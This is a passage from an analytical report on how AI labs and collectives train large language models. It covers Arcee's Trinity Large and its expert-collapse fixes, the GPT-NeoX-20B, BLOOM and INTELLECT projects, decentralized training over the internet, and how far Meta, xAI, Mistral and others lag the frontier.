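Arcee outsourced two of the hardest parts of the job. DatologyAI, which prepares training data, curated all the pre-training text. Prime Intellect, which also trains its own models, managed the GPU clusters. Sirovatka and colleagues list contributors from all three companies.

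| Company | Main contribution | People named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arcee AI | Architecture, training, post-training | 29 |
| DatologyAI | Pre-training data | 30 |
| Prime Intellect | GPU clusters, reinforcement learning software | 7 |

DatologyAI assembled a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, from which Arcee used 17 trillion. More than 8 trillion of DatologyAI's tokens were synthetic. It made most of these by using software to pick good web pages and a language model to rewrite them, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a textbook. The estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP excludes the considerable computing needed to generate the synthetic tokens. Atkins described DatologyAI as almost an extension of Arcee's research team. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed him for Interconnects, pointed out that a group without such a partner could download a free data set, though he expected the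 result to be somewhat worse.

Prime Intellect did more than rent out machines. Arcee used its software for reinforcement learning, and seven Prime Intellect employees are authors of the technical report, including the first two listed.

Much of the rest was free. Arcee built its training program on TorchTitan, an open-source framework, and modified it heavily. It adapted public code for its optimizer, Muon. The mixture-of-experts layers and much of the code that splits text into tokens follow DeepSeek's designs. Atkins said the team spent about two months choosing an architecture from recent papers. It favoured methods that another laboratory had used, that came from a reputable group, or that had convincing experiments behind them. Muon qualified because the Chinese company Moonshot had just used it to train its large Kimi model. Lambert said his own institute would have wanted to test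 such a choice first. Arcee also distilled some of its post-training examples from stronger models.

The 37 outsiders in the table are only a starting point for counting the people Arcee depended on. Some of them may have done little, since the DatologyAI list includes the company's leadership and could be most of its staff. But the table leaves out the data centre's technicians, the engineers who supplied firmware for the new chips, and anyone at Prime Intellect who kept the cluster running without being listed as an author. If each of those groups had between 5 and 20 people, then 50 to 100 outsiders worked on the project in some way, about two or three times Arcee's own staff. Hundreds more people, at least, must have written the free software and published the methods that Arcee used, but they didn't need to know that Arcee existed.

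### What went wrong

Arcee had trained Mini and Nano without much trouble, and Trinity Large at first behaved like them. Then, after about a trillion tokens, its experts began to collapse. The router sent more and more tokens to some experts and almost none to others, and the model stopped improving. Arcee tracked the problem with a measure called MaxVio:

MaxVio = (highest load on any expert − average load) / average load

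A MaxVio of 0 means every expert gets the same number of tokens, and a value of 1 means the busiest expert gets twice the average. In the failed runs, MaxVio stayed steady for a while and then climbed suddenly.

The engineers first tried three targeted remedies, including a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the parameters at each step). Each one helped for a time, and then the collapse returned. Atkins said that the first ten days went like this. Ten days on 2,048 chips is about 490,000 GPU-hours, nearly a third as many as the 33-day run. With little time left, the team made six changes at once:

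- It replaced DeepSeek's method of balancing the experts with a new one of its own.
- It switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.
- It added a z-loss, a small penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from growing too large.
- It added another small penalty for uneven use of experts within a single text.
- It doubled the number of ordinary layers at the start of the network, which have no router, from three to six.
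- It stopped the model from looking across the boundary between unrelated documents that shared a training sequence.

The new balancing method is the most original of these. DeepSeek's version always corrects an expert's routing number by the same amount, so the number keeps jumping back and forth even when the load is nearly right. Arcee made the correction depend on the size of the error:

correction = λ × tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) / average load)

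Here λ is the largest possible correction, and tanh roughly equals its input for small values and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. An expert with twice its share of tokens gets 96 percent of the full correction, and one that is 5 percent over its share gets 10 percent. Arcee also averaged each correction with earlier ones to smooth out noise.

After the six changes, the experts stayed balanced and the final run finished without a loss spike. Nobody knows which change was responsible. The Decoder called DeepSeek's balancing method the root cause, but Sirovatka and colleagues offered that only as a hypothesis and said they had no time to test the changes separately. The z-loss can't have stopped the collapse, because a bug had set its weight to zero. Arcee noticed the bug only when the output scores kept growing, and had to add the z-loss mid-training at a hundredth of the planned strength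 because larger values destabilized the network. An experienced laboratory would probably have caught more of these problems in small trials. Making several plausible repairs at once gave Arcee a working model but a less reliable recipe for the next one.

The B300s also had intermittent faults, which new firmware reduced, and the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Some early versions of PyTorch, the software TorchTitan is built on, did not fully support the chip, and later ones ran slowly on it, so the engineers searched through the daily releases for one that worked. They kept spare machines ready and set an alarm to go off whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step.

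### Results

Arcee planned for Trinity Large's base model to match the base model of GLM-4.5, which Z.ai had released in July 2025. In Arcee's own tests, it roughly did. That put Trinity Large about six months behind a leading open-weight model and further behind the closed ones.

The first version for users, Trinity Large Preview, had only light post-training because pre-training had used most of the cluster time. Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-Preview*, compares it with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was then nine months old. Preview scored higher on a school mathematics competition (24.0 against 19.3 percent) but lower on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science (63.3 against 69.8).

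About two months later, Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking, a reasoning model made from the same base. Arcee reported the scores below for its model and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models at the time.

| Test | Subject | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PinchBench | Agent tasks | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many fields | 83.4 | 89.1 |
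| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 76.3 | 89.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 63.2 | 75.6 |

The near tie on PinchBench is weak evidence of general ability, because both models are close to the top of the scale and Arcee had built Thinking specifically for agent tasks. The gaps of 12 or 13 points in science and programming better show how far Trinity was from the frontier. The only independent result is second-hand. devtake's *Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking is a 399B open MoE*, a post on a small technology site, reports that the model scored 32 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the median for comparable open-weight models was 28. That score would make Trinity a good but not exceptional open model.

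### Arcee in late 2026

Trinity attracted users quickly. According to NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and so has an interest in the story, Preview processed 3.37 trillion tokens in its first two months on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. In September 2026 investors valued Arcee at more than $1 billion. Dina, citing a source who had spoken to Fortune, put the new investment at $150 million or more, at least seven times what the 2025 models cost. Arcee had told investors in January that it wanted to train a model with more than a trillion parameters.

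Its staff had hardly grown by then. AI Engineer's *Local Models* reports that it had 30 employees in June 2026, 14 of them in research. Atkins has said he wants to keep the research and engineering teams small.

McQuade said in September that his target was GLM Flash, another model from Z.ai. He does not claim to be chasing OpenAI or Anthropic. When Thinking came out, Atkins called it in many ways the most powerful open model from outside China, but richer companies have since entered the same field. In October 2026 Reflection AI, a start-up that has raised more than $2 billion, presented an open-weight model that it compared to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models*. The same month Meta released Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable American open-weight model to date, as Vanguard's *Meta unveils new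 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reported. Both claims are the companies' own. If Meta's is right, Arcee, with 13 people and $20 million, was near the front of the American open-weight field for less than a year.

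## Volunteer and open collectives, from GPT-NeoX and BLOOM to INTELLECT-3

Unlike Arcee, which could pay its staff and rent its chips, some groups have trained large models with volunteers and donated computers. Since 2024, several start-ups have also linked chips in many places over ordinary internet connections. With enough people and machines, such an effort might in principle match a leading laboratory without any one member being rich.

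### EleutherAI and GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI formed in July 2020 to make a public copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper but not released. Its members met on Discord, a chat service, and most were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a group with no formal membership, where anyone could join the server, read nearly every discussion and offer to help.

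The group's largest model of that period has 20 billion parameters. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 authors and describes what each of them did. Five built the training infrastructure, including Sid Black, the lead developer. The cloud company CoreWeave provided 96 A100 chips, and the run took 1,830 hours (76 days) and covered about 472 billion tokens.

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (4.72 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP

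The reported speed of 117 trillion operations per second per chip gives a higher total, 7.4 × 10^22 operations. But the software recalculated intermediate results to save memory, which raises the 6 in the formula to about 8, so the two figures agree.

EleutherAI had little compute for experiments. Tests and evaluation took the equivalent of another 920 hours on the cluster, a third of the total, whereas the companies that Denain and Wu examined used three quarters or more of their compute outside the final runs. The team lacked the compute to search for good training settings at full size, so it interpolated between the settings OpenAI had published for two versions of GPT-3. Black and colleagues thought the resulting settings were almost certainly not optimal. They also found a coding error in the network's layers when the run was too far along to restart, though small tests later suggested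 that the error did no harm.

On most tests, GPT-NeoX-20B scored between Curie and DaVinci, the two largest GPT-3 models available through OpenAI's online service. GPT-3 was about two years old by then. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 25.9 percent, against 19.6 for Curie and 40.9 for DaVinci. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 72.0 percent, closer to DaVinci's 75.2. Black and colleagues ranked it thirteenth in size among the dense language models (those without mixture-of-experts layers) known at the time, but it was the largest whose parameters anyone could download.

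Phang and colleagues wrote that unpaid members who began a project with enthusiasm often drifted away, delivered late or did not deliver at all. Others learned very fast, and a few with little background in computing were leading research projects within weeks.

### BigScience and BLOOM

Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing started BigScience, a much bigger collaboration. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report that more than 1,200 people registered and that hundreds contributed directly to the project's results. They divided into 30 working groups on subjects such as data, evaluation, law and the model's effects on society. They trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on data covering 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

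Few of these people were involved in the training run. The paper credits 28 under engineering. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* says that "more than half a dozen" of its full-time employees worked out how to train the model and ran the training from start to finish. It also names six engineers from outside the company as the foundation of that work, and thanks the supercomputer's staff and the teams at Microsoft and Nvidia whose software BLOOM used. That makes roughly 15 central people, or about 1 percent of those who registered, and most of them did the work as part of a paid job. Volunteers could join the engineering group's discussions, but BigScience warned them that joining would not give them access to the supercomputer, because France restricted who could use it.

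BLOOM was trained on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer owned by the French agency GENCI. GENCI said the machine had more than 3,100 GPUs. Training used 384 of them, all A100s, for three and a half months in 2022. The run took 1.08 million GPU-hours and covered 366 billion tokens.

C ≈ 6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Before that, the engineers had spent several months on a failed model with 104 billion parameters. Its training kept diverging, meaning the error rose and did not come back down. They suspected the 16-bit number format, which cannot hold values above about 65,000. For BLOOM they switched to bfloat16, another 16-bit format with a far larger range but fewer digits of precision, which the A100 supports and their earlier chips did not. Olatunji Ruwase, one of the six outside engineers, wrote the optimizer that made this possible. The final run had a single loss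 spike, and the model recovered quickly. One or two GPUs failed each week, and spare machines took over automatically. By that stage, a small crew could run the training.

Le Scao and colleagues judged BLOOM competitive with similar models on many benchmarks, especially after further training on a range of tasks. But it was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, and scaling laws that DeepMind published during the training run implied a ratio closer to 20. By that rule, BigScience should have spent the same compute on a model of about 57 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, more than three times the text it had collected. The team added 25 billion tokens by repeating some of the data, which made little difference to the ratio.

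### Training over slow internet links

Each of these models was trained on a single cluster, but later groups have tried to train without one. Large companies also split training runs between sites, but they own the data centres and can connect them with dedicated fibre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this corporate multi-site training as a separate development from community training over the internet. Here, "decentralized" refers only to community training.

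The difficulty is how much data the sites have to exchange. In the usual method, every site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch. The sites then combine their gradients, which are the adjustments to each parameter calculated from the batch, before starting the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, one exchange would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, and that V3's entire training would take 5,000 years.

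DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes the exchanges much rarer, and other methods make each one smaller. A typical combination works like this:

1. Every site downloads the same copy of the model and takes a different part of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, for example 100, without contacting the others.
3. It subtracts the old parameters from the new ones, which leaves one net change for the whole period.
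4. It compresses this change, by rounding each number to 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, by sending only the largest numbers, or both. It stores whatever the compression left out and adds it to the next exchange.
5. The sites average their changes, apply the average to the shared model, and begin again from the result.

In its simplest form, the last step is:

θ_new = θ_old + η × (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + ... + Δ_n) / n

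Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Δ_i is the net change at site i, n is the number of sites, and η sets how far the shared model moves. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

Prime Intellect, the company that later managed Arcee's clusters, used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. Its sites synchronized after every 100 local steps and sent 8-bit numbers, which together cut traffic by a factor of 400. They alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of synchronizing, so they were idle about 16 percent of the time. To exchange 10 billion 8-bit numbers in both directions in 7 minutes, a site needs a connection of roughly 380 megabits per second, about six times the home speed in Epoch AI's example.

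A newer version, Streaming DiLoCo, could remove most of the waiting. It sends the parameters in portions instead of all at once, lets the sites keep training during the exchange, and uses 4-bit numbers, according to *Import AI 398*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark. DeepMind reported almost the same quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. But it had trained models of only up to 4 billion parameters this way, and its results for 100 billion came from simulations.

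The loss of efficiency comes mainly from the local steps. The copies drift apart as each one learns from its own data, and averaging them undoes some of that learning. Epoch AI cites measurements in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so that a developer would need 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the extra compute for n sites is:

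multiplier ≈ 1.5^(log_8 n)

That gives 2.25 for 64 sites and about 6 for 10,000. The larger figures are extrapolations, and a network of a few large sites would lose much less than one of many home computers.

Another problem with using this method on home computers is that every site has to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research avoids this by giving each site only some of the layers and passing intermediate results from one site to the next. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between layers but quadruples the computation, so link speed matters less for larger models. Pluralis also compressed the intermediate results by up to a hundred times. It has trained a model of 8 billion parameters over the internet and another of 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

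### Pre-trained from nothing or built on borrowed weights

The recent models differ a great deal in how much of the work their developers did.

| Model | Developer | Starting point | Where it trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) | Prime Intellect | nothing | separate sites, over the internet |
| Consilience (40 billion) | Nous Research | nothing | separate sites, over the internet |
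| INTELLECT-2 (32 billion) | Prime Intellect | QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | separate sites, over the internet |
| INTELLECT-3 (106 billion) | Prime Intellect | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, from Z.ai | centralized, up to 512 H200 chips |
| OLMo 3 (up to 32 billion) | Allen Institute for AI | nothing | centralized |

Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-NeoX-20B. Epoch AI estimated its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at about 98, well below the 130 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out a few months earlier. A small Qwen model trained with a similar amount of compute scored about the same, so decentralization probably did not reduce quality much in this case.

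Nous Research trained Consilience on its own network, Psyche. It also developed DeMo, an optimizer that sends the larger adjustments first and accumulates the smaller ones until they are large enough to send.

For its second model, described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections between machines better than pre-training does. Most machines only download a copy of the model, attempt tasks and send back the text, while a smaller group of chips does the training. Those machines can keep attempting tasks with a copy that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait. More than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts did four times as much computing as those training the model.

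INTELLECT-3, from late 2025, is by far the most capable of the three, but Prime Intellect did not use decentralized training for it. In *INTELLECT-3*, a report with 22 authors, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a model that Z.ai had already pre-trained. They report a score of 88.0 percent on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, matching Z.ai's much larger GLM-4.6. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, INTELLECT-3 scored 69.3 percent, 8 percent better than Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base model.

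These are the developer's own results, on subjects where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best. They are still good evidence that about twenty people can post-train the base model at least as well as the company that made it.

The team had to write a lot of software to train the model. Some attempts at a task ran to tens of thousands of tokens, and waiting for the longest would have left many chips idle. The software therefore starts a new attempt as soon as one finishes and updates the model while others are still running. Several successive versions of the model may write parts of one answer, and the software discards attempts that span too many versions. It also sorts tasks by how often the model solves them and drops those the model always or never solves, since the model learns nothing from them.

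The harder tasks needed texts of at least 64,000 tokens, but the chips ran out of memory at about 48,000. Splitting each text across chips made the results less accurate, so the engineers moved part of the data to the machines' main memory and reached 72,000 tokens.

The Allen Institute, a non-profit founded by Paul Allen of Microsoft, is as open as EleutherAI but pays its researchers. It publishes its training data, code and intermediate versions of its models. The largest OLMo 3 model, from November 2025, was trained on between 5 and 6 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the compute used for Arcee's Trinity Large. Salaried staff can do the repetitive work that volunteers tend to abandon, such as fine-tuning the roughly 1,000 models behind the institute's Tülu 3.

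### The compute gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and that the largest frontier models had used about 1,000 times more. That ratio applies to the top of the range, while INTELLECT-1, at the bottom, used about 8,000 times less compute than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Even the top of the range is only about one and a half times the compute BigScience used to train BLOOM in 2022 with one grant of time on a public supercomputer.

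Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had been growing by about 20 times a year since 2020, and frontier runs by about 5 times. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year:

years to close the gap ≈ log(1,000) / log(20 / 5) ≈ 5

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years. The growth rate is less certain than it looks, because the early runs were tiny. Epoch AI also reports 600,000-fold total growth since 2020. Over five full years, that is about 14-fold a year, which would delay the crossing by a year or more.

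At least one large run has taken place since. Own Your Mind's *Training Without a Data Centre*, a podcast page from a site that promotes decentralized AI, reports that a network trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. This is probably Covenant AI's run on its Templar network, which Epoch AI had described as under way. Training such a model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, no more than the previous record.

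Whether growth continues depends mainly on how many chips people will contribute. Epoch AI thought that existing methods could be combined to support much larger runs. It counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which the largest data centres each held less than 2 percent, so in theory there is plenty of spare capacity. Past projects are a better guide to how much of it a network could attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, a 100-day run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the frontier models of 2023 and early 2024. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same investment in AI chips could support about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Bitcoin pays its participants. Epoch AI concluded that decentralized training was unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

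### Whether volunteers could match a laboratory

Compute was the clearest limit on GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI had people who could train a larger model, but it lacked the compute to tune this one properly or repeat a flawed run. Networks that train models over the internet have also been short of compute, and slow connections waste part of what they gather.

BigScience had seven times as much compute and more people than it could use in training. It lacked text and engineers who had trained a model of that size, which is partly why it lost months on the failed one. A thousand extra volunteers could do little about a diverging run and were more useful for work that divides easily, such as finding sources in dozens of languages or writing test questions. Prime Intellect avoided the most expensive stage by using Z.ai's weights, so INTELLECT-3 exists only because a company with far more money gave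 a model away.

None of these groups came close to a leading laboratory in pre-training, and more volunteers alone would not have changed that. But the essential team can be very small. Five people built EleutherAI's training system, and about 15 were central to BLOOM's.

All of them also relied on publicity. EleutherAI worked in the open on a server that anyone could join. BigScience used an invitation-only chat group, according to Phang and colleagues, but it publicly sought participants and published its plans. Decentralized networks leave inspectors no single large site to find, but they have to attract strangers' machines. A covert project could work with a similarly small core team, but it would have to pay for the chips that others donated to these projects and do without public volunteers.

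## Meta and xAI: how far money replaces an experienced organization

The volunteer projects had plenty of willing people but too few chips. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could pay for almost any amount of computing, but both were behind the leading laboratories when they began their biggest spending.

One view is that a company with enough money can build a frontier laboratory. It can buy chips, electricity and data, and most researchers will move if paid enough. Methods get published or leak within months, so the company should catch up in a year or two.

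The opposing view is that the leaders' real advantage is tacit knowledge, or know-how that people have never written down. An engineer who has run several large training jobs can often tell whether a sudden rise in the error will pass. Part of this knowledge belongs to the group, in its shared software and its members' sense of whose judgement to trust. A company can hire fifty excellent people, but they still have to learn to work together.

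Both views can be partly right, since a buyer can hire people who have the tacit knowledge. They differ on how long a new group needs to reach the frontier and whether it can stay there. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough way to check. A model's lag can be defined as:

lag = model's release date − release date of the first model that scored at least as high

Scores for recent models are uncertain by about two points either way, which is nearly two months of progress at the frontier. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies may have better ones in-house.

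### xAI

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with eleven co-founders. Most came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so the company started with people whom existing laboratories had trained. By the autumn of 2025 it employed more than a thousand people, many of them annotators.

xAI's most distinctive purchase was Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said in September 2024 that it had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Training began only 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Lockwood, who cites Nvidia. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $3 billion. xAI had a lot of help. Nvidia described the cluster as built by both companies, and the server maker Supermicro sponsored Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* to show its part in the work. A year later the site had roughly 200,000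 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26, almost twelve times as much. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, the original Colossus could have trained Grok 3 in:

t ≈ (3.5 × 10^26) / (100,000 × 0.3 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.2 × 10^7 seconds, or 137 days

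That fits the dates, since xAI announced Grok 3 about five and a half months after Colossus came online. The run would have cost about $650 million at $2 per GPU-hour. It would have taken about 18 years on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3.

Grok 3 scored 139.1 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month and trained with a similar amount of compute, scored 137.6. Less than two years after its launch, xAI could get about as much out of a giant pre-training run as OpenAI. But DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, which like the other two is not a reasoning model, scored 137.1 with about a hundredth of the compute, and its uncertainty range overlaps with Grok 3's. Money let xAI catch up with OpenAI without first learning to use compute as efficiently as DeepSeek.

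The table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates. For Grok-2 and Grok 3, the dates are for the versions Epoch AI tested, which came weeks or months after xAI first announced the models.

| Model | Release | Score | Best score at the time | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-2 | December 2024 | 130.8 | 136.6 | 3 months |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 144.6 | 4 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 | 3 months |
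| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 156.2 | 3 months |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 162.5 | 7 months |

Grok 4 was xAI's strongest result, scoring within a point of the best model two years after the company's launch. Its three-month lag behind OpenAI's o3, the first model to reach its level, may slightly understate the gap, because o3 had been publicly known since December 2024.

After that xAI lost ground, although it had more chips than ever. Ontiveros and his co-authors already described a "talent exodus" in September 2025, and at least half of the twelve founders had left by early 2026. In November 2025 Musk promised Grok 5 for the first quarter of 2026, according to Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, a Swedish report on the delays, but the model did not come out that quarter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February and renamed it SpaceXAI.

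xAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips and with the help of Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, as Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut* reported. SpaceX had just agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares. Musk himself rated Grok 4.5 as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.7, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Is Closing In On Anthropic's AI Capabilities*. Anthropic had released that model three months earlier, so even his estimate put xAI behind.

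Grok 4.6, from August 2026, came closer. The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI* cites xAI's figures, which put the model at 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Anthropic's Fable 5. The gap was wider on harder programming tests. On DeepSWE, Grok 4.6 scored 65.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 percent. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, Grok 4.6 scored 26 percent, against about 34 percent for both rivals.

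On 10 November Musk wrote that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks before. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* adds that he expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months, though he gave no test results. He also said that xAI had used C and C++ to rewrite much of its software for reinforcement learning and for running models, partly with the help of engineers from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. More than three years after its launch, xAI was still rebuilding tools that an experienced laboratory would want to have settled.

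By then a shortage of chips was probably not holding xAI back. SpaceX reported a profit in its AI unit for the latest quarter, and Lebanon24's *أكثر من 100 شركة تنضم إلى برنامج سبيس إكس للذكاء الفائق* attributes the profit to deals to sell computing at SpaceX's Memphis data centres. A company short of chips for its own models would be less likely to sell so much computing to others.

### Meta

Meta, unlike xAI, already had an experienced organization. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was one point below the best model in the world, but Meta's next major release went much worse.

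| Model | Release | Score | Best score at the time | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | 1 month |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 | 7 months |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | 5 months |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | 162.5 | 7 months |

Maverick scored 11.6 points below the leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 7 of those points separated Gemini from GPT-4.5, the best model that did not use long chains of reasoning. Maverick did not use them either, so most of its deficit came from a method that Meta had been slow to adopt. The rest came from Maverick being weaker than GPT-4.5. Maverick scored the same as DeepSeek-V3, which was more than three months older, and its training used an estimated 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, against 3.3 × 10^24 for V3. The Maverick estimate leaves out Behemoth, a far larger model that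 Meta trained as a teacher for Maverick and did not release. Fortune (2026) recounts that some outsiders also accused Meta of training on test questions, which an executive then at Meta denied.

Meta fell behind even though it had the chips, the money and a team that had recently succeeded. This counts against the view that capital is enough, but it also shows that tacit knowledge goes out of date, since a group's experience with one method can be much less useful when the field moves to another.

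Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by paying for new leadership. In June 2025 he announced Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in the company, about 700 times what Arcee spent on all its 2025 models.

Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta executives replied that only a few senior people could get offers of that size. According to press reports, the largest packages exceeded $200 million over several years. One recruit, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and became the laboratory's chief scientist.

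Muse Spark came out in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. According to The Next Web (2026), Wang wrote that his team had rebuilt everything in nine months, with "new infrastructure, new architecture, new data pipelines". Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that the new methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Maverick, that would be less than 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what BigScience used for BLOOM. Nobody outside Meta has confirmed Meta's claim. Meta also described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", on which it tests each generation before training a larger one, so it probably used less compute for the model than it could have.

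Muse Spark was capable but uneven in tests. daily.dev reports that it ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index and led on HealthBench Hard, a set of medical questions. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, it scored 42.5, while its main rivals scored about 76. It was also weak at programming and agent tasks, according to *Life After Llama*. Its distance from the frontier is uncertain. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's table gave it a score of 155.1 instead of 152.6, which would cut the lag from five months to two.

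In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 51, behind Grok 4.5 at 54 and Claude Fable 5 at 60. Meta's score had risen by less than two points in three months, while the best score had risen by almost four. Until June only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached 51, so Meta had returned to the leading group. But a Meta employee told Axios in *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) that the company still felt behind, and a former employee said in *Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* that Wang and Zuckerberg had "set a pretty low bar" for Muse Spark.

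Rebuilding the team also left some staff feeling "whiplashed," according to Fortune. Zuckerberg later set up a second AI unit alongside Wang's, which many people saw as a hedge in case Wang's new laboratory failed.

### Famous founders and a mid-sized firm

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of investors paying for reputation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It raised about $3 billion within a year with a staff of a few dozen. Epoch AI's list, which runs to early August 2026, includes no model from the company. Safe Superintelligence said at the start that it would release nothing before it had built a safe superintelligence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is behind or ahead of other labs. Gross left in 2025 to join Meta.

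Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, largely with former colleagues, and raised $2 billion that summer. In July 2026 it released its first large models, Inkling, which scored 148.7, and Inkling-Small, which scored 150.2 (the difference is within the margin of error). Both were close to GPT-5's level, about eleven months after GPT-5. By then Meta and OpenAI had hired away several of the founders, which shows that a company that attracts people with money and reputation can lose them, and their knowledge, to a richer one.

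Mistral, a French company, started with less. One researcher from DeepMind and two from Meta who had worked on the first Llama founded it in 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. Mistral 7B, released that September, scored 111.8, higher than a version of Meta's Llama 2 nearly twice its size. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, scored 2.5 points below the best model and had a lag of three to four months. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $39 million at the rent and efficiency assumed above for Grok 3. By then, Mistral had raised roughly €1 billion in equity and debt.

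Mistral's later models lagged further behind. Medium 3 was eight months behind in May 2025, and Medium 3.5, which scored 142.5, was sixteen months behind in April 2026. The leaders had increased their spending enormously, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in the same week as Medium 3.5, scored 149.2 with less than half the pre-training compute Mistral had used for Large 2 two years earlier. Mistral could have afforded such a run, so it probably lacked some mixture of better methods, compute for experiments and people to do them. It may also have chosen to put more effort into serving its customers than into chasing the frontier.

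### Time from money to a near-frontier model

Here, a model is near-frontier if it was less than six months behind the frontier. Time is measured from a company's launch or first large funding or, for Meta, from the announcement of its new laboratory.

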